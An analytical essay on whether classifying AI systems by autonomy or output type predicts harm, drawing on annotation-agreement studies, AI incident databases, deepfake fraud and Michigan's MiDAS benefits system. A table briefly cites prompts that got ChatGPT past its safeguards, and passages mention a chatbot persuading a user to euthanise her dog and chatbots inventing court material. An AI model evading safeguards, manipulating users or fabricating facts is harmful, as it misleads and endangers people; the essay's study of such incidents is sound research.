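Only 13% of the respondents described themselves as highly familiar with AI, and on average they finished the survey in under 11 minutes. Professional inspectors would presumably do better, but the survey gives only weak support for this. Self-reported familiarity made no significant difference to accuracy, and 11 US government staff who took the same survey matched the experts on 58% of features, compared with 52% for the online workers. The staff also agreed on impact more often than on autonomy, but only four to six of them classified each system, which is too few to test the pattern.

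The short descriptions could have lowered agreement by leaving out details that an inspector could ask about. One described a tool that scores the quality of face photographs but didn't say exactly where people use it, and respondents assigned it to sectors ranging from communication to public administration. The descriptions could also have raised agreement, because every respondent read the same words, whereas a manufacturer, a regulator and a journalist would each start with different information about a product.

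The descriptions also already specified what counted as "the system", which the early notes list as an open problem. It isn't obvious where a system ends and its surroundings begin, or whether two similar systems from different developers should count as one entry or two.

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied people closer to the real task, asking 78 employees of a large industrial company to classify AI systems under the EU's AI Act with an online questionnaire. The Act classifies systems mainly by purpose, so this doesn't test a functional taxonomy, but the employees had similar trouble. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. In the smaller observed group, people struggled most with systems that had many functions or unfinished features, and several misclassified a system because they considered how someone might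 misuse it instead of what it was for. Schnitzer and colleagues didn't measure how often the final answers were right.

### Experts who can read the code

Better information doesn't remove the disagreement. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, had three researchers inspect the source code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for AI agents. They scored five features on three levels each. Overall kappa was 0.64, but it varied by feature:

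| Feature | Kappa |
|---|---|
| How the agents' interactions are organised | 0.67 |
| How people stay involved | 0.65 |
| What environment the agents can reach | 0.60 |
| How well users can monitor them | 0.47 |
| What actions they can take | 0.30 |

The lowest figure is for the feature that matters most for distinguishing advising from acting. Cihon and colleagues note that developers can add their own tools or a second toolkit, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an agent can do. If the formula from the two-class example applied here, a kappa of 0.30 would reduce a fivefold difference in harm to about 2.1-fold. This is only a rough guide because there are three levels and just ten applications.

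Human involvement can be hard to score even in AutoGen, which has a setting that makes an agent ask for human input always, never, or only when deciding whether to stop. One application can contain several agents, and the one that talks to the user may consult them constantly while others write and run code without asking anybody. The setting also doesn't record what people are approving. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that asks only after trying several search tools, and conclude that it might depend on the actions involved.

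### Training coders, and using language models instead

Training can greatly increase agreement. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), two annotators practised on 100 reports of failures by coding agents. They then labelled 30 and 39 new reports and reached kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 with the first author. These figures measure how well the annotators had learned the first author's reading of the categories. A second team that trained separately might learn a different reading. The annotators were also sorting failures, which may be easier than sorting systems.

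A high kappa can also depend on how researchers calculate it. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), two researchers coded how much autonomy software developers would accept from AI, and their weighted kappa was 0.94. The weighting counts a two-level disagreement four times as much as a one-level disagreement. That suits a study of general attitudes, but it would give one-level disagreements too little weight for a law that applied above a certain level, since a one-level mistake could then decide whether the law covered a product.

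Language models now match people on some labelling tasks. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) compared a model with two annotators in labelling how organisations had responded to AI incidents. The model's kappa was 0.84 with one annotator and 0.88 with the other, higher than the annotators' 0.76 with each other. But the annotators' kappa was only 0.17 for one category, protections against conflicts of interest. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model's agreement with researchers on which work tasks an incident involved rose from 0.76 to 0.97 after the researchers refined its instructions. Both figures come from the same 100 incidents, so the model may do less well on new ones.

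*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model, Mistral Small 3.2, could sort 339 invented AI systems into four risk tiers when it could look up the AI Act's articles. The model correctly identified 89% of the prohibited systems and 88% of the high-risk ones, but only 29% of the minimal-risk ones, placing about 70 of those 99 in a higher tier. Davvetas and colleagues blame the Act, which defines the top two tiers in detail but leaves the boundary between the lower two unclear. The answer key also came from a language model, which wrote a description of each system to fit an assigned tier, and legal experts have yet to validate it. The scores therefore measure how often Mistral's classification matched the tier assigned to the other model.

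Classification mistakes in one direction reduce the difference in harm rates between classes less than random mistakes do. Suppose there are 100 systems in each of the two classes from the first example, and 70 of the safer ones are mistakenly placed in the more dangerous class. That class's harm rate falls from 10% to 6.7%, while the safer class's rate stays at 2%. The rates still differ by a factor of more than three, but duties meant for dangerous systems now apply to 70 safe ones.

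### What coarse bands lose

People might agree more if they had fewer classes to choose from. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) compared agreement on larger and smaller sets of labels, but its coders were AI models labeling emotional-support conversations. Their average kappa was 0.63 with ten labels and 0.72 after the researchers merged those labels into three groups. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used only two bands of autonomy for AI agents, and two trained coders reached a kappa of 0.95.

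In the low band, the user takes part in each step. In the high band, the agent leads, and the user delegates the task, approves the agent's proposals or watches. That puts roughly the top three of Feng and colleagues' five levels in one class. The coding agent from the previous section would be in the high band both before and after its owner removed the approval step, so comparing the bands couldn't show whether that step prevented any harm. If agents that need approval caused harm 2% of the time, agents that don't caused it 10% of the time, and both were equally common, the band would show only the combined rate of 6%.

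Wang and colleagues stopped at two because incident reports rarely include enough detail about approval rules and permissions for anyone to code them reliably, even with more training.

Researchers can instead keep the finer labels, mark the doubtful ones and calculate how much they could change the results. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) does this for 487 public disclosures about AI agents and similar systems. It records whether the agent itself acted or a person acted on its output, and flags 113 of these labels as debatable. Of the cases labeled as the agent acting, 33% involved realized harm. Reassigning the debatable cases could lower that share to 27% or raise it to 42%.

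## What can incident databases show about risk?

Even if AI systems are labeled with perfect consistency, researchers can't tell which classes cause harm without a list of harmful events to compare the labels with. For AI in general, that list comes mostly from the news. Three public databases are meant to cover every kind of AI, and they differ in who finds the cases and what counts as one.

### How an event becomes a record

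Anyone can send a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident or belongs to an existing one. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues credited 96 named submitters with more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites. The editors accept "alleged" harm, so an unproven accusation can qualify. They use "issue" for a harm that hasn't yet happened or been detected, and "variant" for a repeat of a known failure by the same system. According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), the database's incident numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026.

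The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on editors but has a wider scope, including job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. According to *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of harms from speech generators, the repository's entries can be systems or data as well as incidents and issues, so an entry need not be an event. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that the repository held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024.

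The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically collects articles from Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, and groups those about the same event. It lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards. One of the latest is a lawsuit in which Icecat, a Dutch data company, accuses OpenAI of training ChatGPT on Icecat's product database without permission.

To make the three databases comparable, Allmendinger and colleagues dropped the OECD events in which they found no harm or no contribution from AI, then merged duplicates. Of the 9,001 remaining incidents, 6,129, or about two-thirds, came only from the OECD's monitor and were missing from both of the databases that editors compile by hand.

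As of July 2025, there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The choice of definition can change which systems look dangerous. CSET's annotators use a stricter definition of harm than the AI Incident Database does, requiring a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and a harm that someone experienced. Among the incidents they annotated, 6 of the 15 involving education met the stricter definition, compared with 14 of the 16 involving law enforcement.

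### Incidents sorted by language models

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to label 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database and collects no cases of its own. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, first summarises the reports, lists the harms and classifies the incident. It then rates the severity of each harm from that list alone, because Mylius found that commentary in the original articles led to mistakes.

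Spot-checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, and by much more for a few. That figure does not cover the accuracy of the tracker's other labels, such as autonomy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has not yet completed a systematic validation study and advises people to treat the patterns as indicative. Some patterns have already changed. The share of incidents in the AI Act's high-risk tier was 35% in one version of the tracker and 26% in another, though the set of incidents had also grown.

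In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection. They started with 683 million records, mostly news articles, used keywords to find those about AI, and had a language model pick out reports of specific events. This left 264,776 reports, which another model grouped into 54,386 incidents, more than 30 times as many as in the AI Incident Database.

Grouping reports into incidents is difficult. When Zhang and colleagues linked reports through chains of matches (A resembles B, and B resembles C), more than 260,000 reports merged into one "incident". They therefore required every report in a group to match every other. This stricter rule splits some events into several incidents, and in a test it turned 351 known incidents into 476. If it split events at the same rate throughout, the 54,386 incidents would represent about 40,000 actual ones.

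RiskNet's size doesn't make it representative, because about two-thirds of its event reports come from a commercial collection of negative Chinese-language news. It also has no label for autonomy, so it can't be used to test the autonomy scales without further coding.

### What CSET's autonomy labels count

CSET's annotators record more about function than most annotators do. Their form, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, has fields for the autonomy level, the system's task (such as computer vision or robotics), its data inputs, the physical system it was part of, and whether it could affect physical objects. It has no field for the OECD's four output types. According to the instructions, annotators will probably lack the information to fill in the task field because they work from press reports.

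An older set of CSET labels, AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, covers 100 incidents and gives these totals:

| Autonomy | Role of the person | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| High | None in carrying out the action | 31 |
| Medium | Oversees an action the system decided on | 36 |
| Low | Decides and acts, with the system's support | 14 |
| Unclear | | 10 |
| No level listed | | 9 |

Systems that acted alone thus appear more than twice as often as systems that only advised, but this doesn't show that they are twice as dangerous, because nobody knows what share of all systems in use act alone. They account for 31 of the 81 incidents with a clear level, or 38%. If they made up 10% of all systems in use, their lift would be 3.8, but if they made up 60%, it would be 0.6, and acting alone would look safer than average.

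Even the order of the raw counts is uncertain. If all 19 incidents without a clear level involved advisory systems, those systems would account for 33 incidents, compared with 31 for systems that acted alone.

The annotators established that harm had occurred in 41 of the 100 incidents, classed 15 as near misses and couldn't tell in the other 44. Eight incidents involved deaths. The totals list deaths and autonomy levels separately, so readers have to check the individual records to find out how autonomous the systems in the fatal incidents were.

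Later incidents show a different pattern. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the number involving fully autonomous systems has fallen every year since 2022, and that the large majority of incidents involve systems under human control. This may be partly because people now report different kinds of incidents. CSET's annotators judged only 4 of their 100 incidents to be deliberate or expected, whereas the MIT tracker labels about half of its incidents as intentional. The two definitions differ, but the database certainly contains many more scams and faked videos than it used to. Someone who makes a fake video of a politician controls the tool, so adding many such cases lowers the share of incidents involving autonomous systems even if cars and robots are no safer.

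### What a denominator changes

Researchers can rarely compare a count of AI incidents with a rate, but they can for driverless cars in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies to report incidents within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used these records from December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly number of incidents barely changed, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. The paper concludes that more driving, rather than more danger, explains the number of incidents. The decline in the rate is uncertain, because a trend at least that strong would appear about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant.

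Nobody publishes anything like those mileage reports for most AI systems, so people use other comparisons. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that incident reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024. The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, but neither gives a rate of harm, because the amount of news about AI doesn't measure how much people use it.

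Wang and colleagues coded 695 incidents involving AI agents as low or high autonomy. They drew no inference from the difference in counts because the data include only incidents that became public. They used the two groups to study how the same failure takes a different form when an agent does more of the work.

### Why crashes get recorded and biased scores don't

Knowing how many systems were in use still wouldn't be enough to calculate a rate of harm, because the databases contain only the harms that someone reported and an editor or program found. In RiskNet, the most heavily covered incident has 151 news reports, but about 30% of incidents have only one and would have been missed without it. There are probably many more incidents that no one wrote about.

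Companies rarely report AI incidents in their securities filings. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them.

Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. About 15 of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, one of the editors, explains that faked election videos led him to look at the local press and then work backwards through older coverage. He had made similar searches of Balkan news in the previous quarter. These searches make the database more complete, but they also mean that a rise in recorded incidents can come from one editor's reading. Atherton warns against treating clusters like the one from Kosovo as a measure of how often harm occurs.

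Entries also differ widely in how much harm they cover. Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned over harmless images. Incident 1566 covers one person in Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to a faked voice. Two delivery robot crashes into Chicago bus shelters, two days apart, count as two incidents, while robotaxis driving into closed construction zones in two states count as one. Any count of incidents by class depends on how events are grouped into entries.

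The most serious gap is in harm that no single victim can see. Suppose a hiring tool ranks older applicants slightly too low, and 2,000 of them miss out on interviews over a year. Each receives an ordinary rejection, and only someone with access to the employer's data could find the pattern. A crash, by contrast, has a date, a place and witnesses. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) call the AI Incident Database's own definition "eventy" and report a backlog in the review queue of material that didn't fit it. RiskNet has a similar bias because it keeps only reports that identify an actor, an AI system, a type of incident, and a time or place.

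Incident databases do sometimes include diffuse harm, typically after somebody has investigated it. The AI Incident Database has an entry on the allegation that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues say such cases are among the hardest to analyse, because it's unclear whether the recommendations harmed any particular viewer.

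This bias probably affects some functional classes more than others. Accidents caused by machines that move are easier to notice than small errors that systems for scoring or ranking people spread over thousands of decisions. When an official makes the final decision, a journalist may blame the official and never learn that software was involved. Raw counts would then exaggerate the danger of acting systems relative to advisory ones, even if every label were correct.

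### What aviation learns from voluntary reports

Aviation has used incomplete incident data for decades. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew in the United States have been able to confidentially report mistakes and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Nobody knows what fraction of events people report, so NASA cautions that the number of reports on a problem is at best a minimum and doesn't show how common the problem is.

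The reports are valuable because they explain how things go wrong. If several crews describe acting on an instruction meant for another flight with a similar call sign, an airline can change the call signs without knowing how often the mix-up happens. Rates come from other data, such as deaths and distance flown. According to the AI Incident Database, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which voluntary reports could not have established.

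AI incident records can be used in the same way. CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* uses them to describe six ways AI leads to harm, including misuse, cyberattacks and AI failures. But these accounts are generally less informative than a pilot's, because they come from journalists and lawsuits and often leave out how the system was set up. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) draw lessons from reporting systems in other fields and propose combining mandatory and voluntary reports.

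### Questions the records can answer

Incident databases can show whether a class of AI system has any recorded incidents. CSET's 14 low-autonomy incidents show that advisory systems do sometimes feature in AI incidents. Finding no incidents for a class would be reassuring only if people used those systems widely and their failures were the sort that reporters notice.

The databases can also help show whether different classes cause different kinds of harm, even when they badly distort the totals. Suppose acting and advisory systems each cause 900 harms. Suppose also that the press reports physical injuries ten times as often as financial losses, and any harm from an acting system twice as often as the same harm from an advisory one.

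| | Physical injuries | Financial losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting systems, actual | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Acting systems, recorded | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Advisory systems, actual | 100 | 800 | 900 |
| Advisory systems, recorded | 25 | 20 | 45 |

The record would contain four times as many harms from acting systems as from advisory ones, although the two classes cause equally many. Most recorded harms would be physical, even though most actual harms are financial. But the ratio of injuries to financial losses would still be four times as high for acting systems as for advisory ones (5 against 1.25), as it is in reality (0.5 against 0.125).

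This works because each bias multiplies a whole row or column and so cancels out. It would fail if the biases interacted. For example, if journalists blamed the software when a robot injured a patient, but blamed the surgeon when a surgeon followed bad software advice, the record would overstate the association between systems that act and physical harm.

A single well-documented case can show that a supposedly safe class of AI systems includes one that causes severe harm. Police facial recognition is typically advisory, since the software suggests a match and officers decide whether to make an arrest. In two cases that Atherton lists, Maryland police allegedly arrested and detained Kimberlee Williams in 2021 after relying on such a match, and police reportedly arrested Robert Dillon of Florida in 2024 after a false one. Two cases can't show how often matches lead to wrongful arrests, but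 a regulator who exempted all advisory systems from inspection would exempt the software used in both.

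## Does the type of output predict harm?

Content, the one output type that didn't fit the order from prediction to recommendation to decision, now probably accounts for more recorded incidents than the other three combined. The MIT tracker doesn't use these four types, but it labels each incident with the AI system's main purpose, which is a similar classification.

### Fake videos, voices and images

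The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the most common purpose in its tracker is generating deepfake videos, which are realistic fakes of real people saying or doing things they never did. Incidents involving image, voice and video generators have risen sharply since 2022 and now make up around half of the total in the initiative's figures. That half excludes incidents involving chatbots and other text generators, which also produce content.

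Much of this harm is deliberate. The tracker's model classifies about half of all incidents as intentional, and that share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share it attributes to people rather than AI also rose, while the share it attributes to a system's lack of ability or robustness fell. Malicious actors are the largest of the tracker's seven risk categories, and the vast majority of incidents in that category involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

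Other counts of recent incidents are similar. TechRound, a technology news site, reports that Cybernews found fake audio, video or images in 179 of 346 incidents from 2025. Of the 132 fraud cases, 107 used deepfakes. One woman in Florida lost $15,000 after hearing a fake version of her daughter's voice. Atherton describes impersonation for profit as the most common theme among the 108 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between November 2025 and January 2026.

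The older schemes did little to predict this. The OECD rated GPT-3's autonomy as low because a person had to act on its text. The same reasoning applies to a deepfake, which can't transfer money by itself, but the person who acts on a deepfake is often the victim. Requiring a person to act on the output protects people only if that person is in a position to question it, and scammers choose someone who isn't.

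### Are generators more dangerous, or just more popular?

Nobody knows what share of the AI systems in use are image, voice and video generators, so their lift can't be calculated. If they caused half of all incidents, their lift would be 2 if they made up a quarter of the systems in use, but only 1 if they made up half. Mengesha and colleagues could not determine whether deepfake scams were becoming more harmful per attempt, because scammers don't declare their attempts and failed scams go unreported. They could classify the trend for voice-clone fraud only by using a weak denominator, the population at risk rather than the people fraudsters targeted.

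News coverage probably exaggerates the share of incidents that involve deepfakes, since a fake video of a celebrity makes a better story than a faulty credit score. But counting incidents can also understate the harm. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in December 2025. That is about 160,000 a day, far too many for an incident database to list individually. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data for harms this common.

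The choice of records also affects how large a problem misuse appears to be. In the full collection that Allmendinger and colleagues assembled, malicious actors and misuse account for 43% of incidents and failures of AI systems for 13%. Among the incidents they could match to listed companies' securities filings, misuse falls to 8% and system failures rise to 30%, largely because 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents don't name any organisation that provided or deployed the AI.

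Even if the shares in the record were accurate, they would be a poor guide to the future. Booth reports that before 2023, the systems mentioned most often in incident reports included driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation. Since then, deepfake video has been mentioned more often than all three combined. A regulator who used the record in 2022 to choose which systems to inspect would have concentrated on those three just before deepfakes overtook them.

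The class "deepfake video generation" is also a problem because the tracker's model assigns it after the incident, using a report that somebody made a deepfake. The same software may also make adverts, film effects and training videos. A regulator classifying it before release would have to call it a video generator, a class that includes all the harmless uses. The tracker's figures therefore can't show how well the deepfake class would have predicted harm.

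### Who gets hurt by generated content

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on content. It covers 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Two of the researchers read every case and recorded what the system produced, who was harmed and how, and what had gone wrong.

| Output | Incidents |
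|---|---|
| Text | 219 |
| Images | 93 |
| Video | 76 |
| Audio | 49 |
| More than one of these | 62 |

Malicious use was the most common failure, contributing to 198 incidents. Problems with how people used the systems came up 301 times in all, compared with 118 for development and testing, 112 for design and 9 for release. (An incident could have several problems.) Malicious use was the leading failure for every format except text, where systems commonly hallucinated, presenting false information as fact.

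Most incidents harmed people who hadn't used the system. For example, fraudsters impersonated executives to steal from their companies, and others made pornographic images of people without their knowledge. The AI Incident Database lists a 2026 case in which school students in Tasmania reportedly made such images of female classmates. Li and colleagues argue that this weakens accountability, because the people who choose to use generative AI get the benefits while others suffer most of the harm. The subject of a deepfake can't respond by switching products, as a customer who gets false answers from a chatbot can.

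It also affects which safeguards work. Problems in development and testing caused most of the harm to users, while problems in how systems were used caused the vast majority of harm to everyone else. Making a model more accurate therefore mainly protects its users, and may also help people commit fraud.

Li and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, which covered 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI. In that study most of the harm was unintended, and most victims were interacting with the system themselves. Li and colleagues conclude that generative AI causes harm in a different way from older AI. This is plausible, but the studies also used different methods. Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents, whereas Li and colleagues did it by hand and assumed that harm had occurred when a report didn't establish it. In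 one case a chatbot persuaded its user to have her dog put down, and they coded the decision as a mistake without knowing whether it was.

### Misuse and other causes that output types miss

A fraudster can make a fake video with the same generator that a film studio uses for special effects. The system and the type of output are the same, but only the fraudster intends harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET report, explains why developers can't easily separate the two uses. A safeguard that stops a model from writing scam emails will probably also block some honest ones, because the model can't detect what the user plans to do with them.

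Misuse is one of six mechanisms that Hoffmann identified from more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The table gives some of her cases. She didn't sort them by output type, so the last column involves some judgement.

| Mechanism | Cases | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design: the developer intends harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people | Content |
| | Shopping sites that allegedly rigged their search results to favour their own products | Recommendation |
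| Misuse: only the user intends harm | Hateful imitations of celebrities' voices | Content |
| | Trolls who got TikTok posts removed by reporting them in large numbers | Decision |
| Attack: someone exploits a weakness in the system | Prompts that got ChatGPT past its safeguards | Content |
| AI failure: the system makes errors or is biased | COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend | Prediction |
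| | An Arkansas algorithm that set hours of home care | Decision |
| Failure of human oversight: people don't correct the system | NarxCare, a score for the risk of opioid misuse | Prediction |
| Integration harm: a working system has bad side effects where people use it | Amazon search results that promoted vaccine misinformation | Recommendation |

Every output type appears under at least two mechanisms. People also misuse systems that don't generate content. The TikTok trolls, for example, exploited a system that decides which posts to remove. But Hoffmann finds that misuse of general-purpose systems, such as chatbots and image generators, is more common in the database than misuse of specialised ones. Knowing that a system generates content therefore helps predict how likely people are to misuse it, but not whether a particular user will.

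To check that the six mechanisms applied to newer cases, Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. In 48 others she couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or had built one to cause harm. She concludes that most incidents were unintentional, whereas the MIT tracker puts the intentional share at about half. Part of the gap may arise because, in borderline cases, she assumed harm was unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise.

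Hoffmann mainly argues that different mechanisms of harm require different preventive measures. Better testing can reduce AI failures but won't overcome the limits of human oversight, and security measures do nothing about integration harm. She also argues that harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability, and that a system's context and governance matter more. Her cases show that simple, specialised systems can do serious harm, but not how often they do so compared with more capable ones, which would require knowing how widely people use each.

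Some causes of harm lie more in an organisation than in its software. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examines 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 and attributes many of them to poor organisational decisions and failures to comply with the law. A company that collects personal data illegally can use it to train any of the four types of system.

### One kind of score, several uses

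Systems with the same type of output and the same error rate can cause very different harm, depending on how people use them. Suppose a score wrongly flags 1,000 of the 10,000 people it rates. If a shop uses it to decide who sees an advert for running shoes, 1,000 people see an advert that doesn't interest them. If judges use it at bail hearings, up to 1,000 people may wait for their trials in jail. If a welfare office uses it to look for benefit fraud, 1,000 honest claimants may face an investigation.

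Three of Hoffmann's cases show similar differences in practice:

| System | What it predicts | Use | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will reoffend | Bail and sentencing | Excessive bail and longer sentences, especially for Black defendants |
| NarxCare | Whether a patient will misuse opioids or overdose | Prescribing | Untreated pain |
| Starbucks's scheduling tool | How busy a shop will be | Assigning shifts | Unpredictable hours and income |

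The harms also had different causes. COMPAS made biased errors. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones, and one judge admitted that a score had influenced him towards a harsher sentence. A more accurate score would have helped the defendants. Doctors were afraid to overrule NarxCare's score because the authorities in some states can use the prescription data to prosecute them. Starbucks's tool may have predicted customer numbers well, but the company used it to save money without considering its baristas' need for regular hours, so more accurate predictions probably wouldn't have helped them.

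It can also be hard to assign a system a single output type. The Starbucks tool predicted how many customers would come and then allocated shifts, so it could count as a system that predicts, recommends or decides.

### Different outputs in health care

If some output types were inherently more dangerous than others, we might see the difference among systems that serve a similar purpose. Health care has systems with all four output types, although they don't do exactly the same job.

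NarxCare's predictions and the Arkansas algorithm's decisions both led to people going without care they needed. The Arkansas algorithm drastically cut the hours of help that some disabled people received, even when their health hadn't changed. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and got the hours wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Nobody found the errors until a lawsuit forced the state and its supplier to examine the software.

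Amazon's recommendations did a different kind of harm by promoting health misinformation. An audit found that Amazon ranked products containing misinformation above accurate ones in searches for common vaccine terms, and showed more of them to customers who had looked at such products. Chatbots, which produce content, can also misinform people about their health. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as in 2024.

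The kind of harm in these cases seems to depend on who receives the output. NarxCare and the Arkansas algorithm gave their outputs to institutions that control access to care, while Amazon and the chatbots gave theirs directly to the public. If a chatbot wrote a report advising an insurer to refuse an operation, its output would still be classed as content, but the harm would resemble the harm in Arkansas.

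We can't tell from these cases which output type causes harm most often. Only the Arkansas case has a known error rate, and we have it because of a lawsuit. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* says that some harm to children comes from how a system is designed to interact with them, and that checking its outputs one at a time can't reveal this harm. An error rate for a chatbot's individual answers would therefore miss it.

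### Kind of harm, and how severe it is

Output type is better at predicting the kind of harm, particularly when researchers divide content into formats. A voice generator, unlike a credit score, can be used to impersonate someone's daughter. Li and colleagues found several strong patterns of this sort. Malicious use that caused psychological harm mostly involved fake pornography, and hallucinations that harmed people's rights almost always involved false information in court. The court cases usually required both a chatbot to invent something and the person using it to submit it without checking.

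Severity varies widely within a single output type. Generated content, for example, includes fake pornography, frauds against companies, and the flood of machine-written stories that led several magazines to close their online submissions. Severity can also change over time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that harm from toxic and malicious content has become more severe over the past seven years, with fewer incidents rated "negligible" each year.

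Any ranking of output types by severity would also be unreliable because people disagree about how severe an incident is. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot in which two experts rated the severity of ten types of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was only 0.31 (weighted kappa), lower than their agreement on each incident's EU AI Act tier (0.56).

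### The case for labelling synthetic media

Classifying AI systems by output type is most useful for duties that concern the output itself, such as the AI Act's requirement to mark synthetic media. Many deepfakes work because people mistake them for real recordings, so marking them can help whether they imitate a politician, a chief executive or a relative. In 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly pushed down the US stock market, and a reliable mark might have exposed it before traders reacted.

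This kind of duty also doesn't need the class to predict harm well. Most generated pictures are harmless, but marking them takes little effort. Sending inspectors to every company with an image generator would take far more, and would make sense only if the class predicted harm much better.

Li and colleagues support tools that detect synthetic content or record where a file came from. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs back one such system, Content Credentials, which uses watermarks and data attached to the file. But Booth noted in January 2026 that the popular image generator Midjourney didn't support it, and a scammer can choose a tool that leaves no mark. Every tool that Li and colleagues could identify behind a fake nude image was built on an open-source model, which people can run and modify themselves. More than a third of the incidents since 2023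 involved an unknown AI developer, according to Booth, so investigators often don't know which tool to look at.

Marking also does little about harm that doesn't depend on deception. Ding and Suresh, whom Li and colleagues cite, point out that a fake nude image can hurt its subject even when everyone can tell it's fake. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation is limited mainly by how widely people can distribute it, not by how easily they can make it. Hoffmann suggests banning the development and use of systems whose purpose is unacceptable. Lawmakers would have to define such a ban by purpose, because an app that turns photographs of classmates into fake nudes has the same type of output as one that removes red-eye.

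## Are systems that advise safer than systems that act?

The case for keeping AI systems advisory depends on people questioning what the system tells them. Doctors and benefits officers are supposed to do this, whereas scammers pick victims who are in no position to question a fake voice. A person who takes the final step can catch the system's errors, weigh circumstances missing from its data, and answer for the result. If people do this well, a system that recommends a penalty should do less harm than one that imposes it.

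Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands have all used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software mostly acted in Michigan and Australia and advised in the Netherlands, and all three cases ended in scandal.

### Michigan: the same software with and without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. A federal court opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by people the agency had accused of fraud, describes how the system worked. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with benefit claims and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records didn't match. If the person didn't reply within 10 days (14 by post), MiDAS recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the person wrote that the mistake was accidental.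 MiDAS then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could seize tax refunds. Patti Jo Cahoo, who hadn't answered her questionnaire, faced a penalty of $28,380 on top of repaying $7,095 in benefits.

The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", since it followed fixed rules, but its function clearly makes it a system that acts.

The agency stopped MiDAS from deciding fraud cases in August 2015. Staff had warned that it was finding fraud too often, according to the court's later ruling in the same case. The agency then rechecked 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

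| Who made the original finding | Findings | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

This is an unusually good comparison, because one program started both groups of cases, in the same state and over the same two years. Findings that had gone to an investigator were about half as likely to be reversed. Some of that difference may come from which cases the agency sent to investigators. A reversal also doesn't mean the person owed nothing. In most of them, the agency decided that people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. (The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier and smaller review of 22,427 cases, which the Associated Press (2017) reported.)

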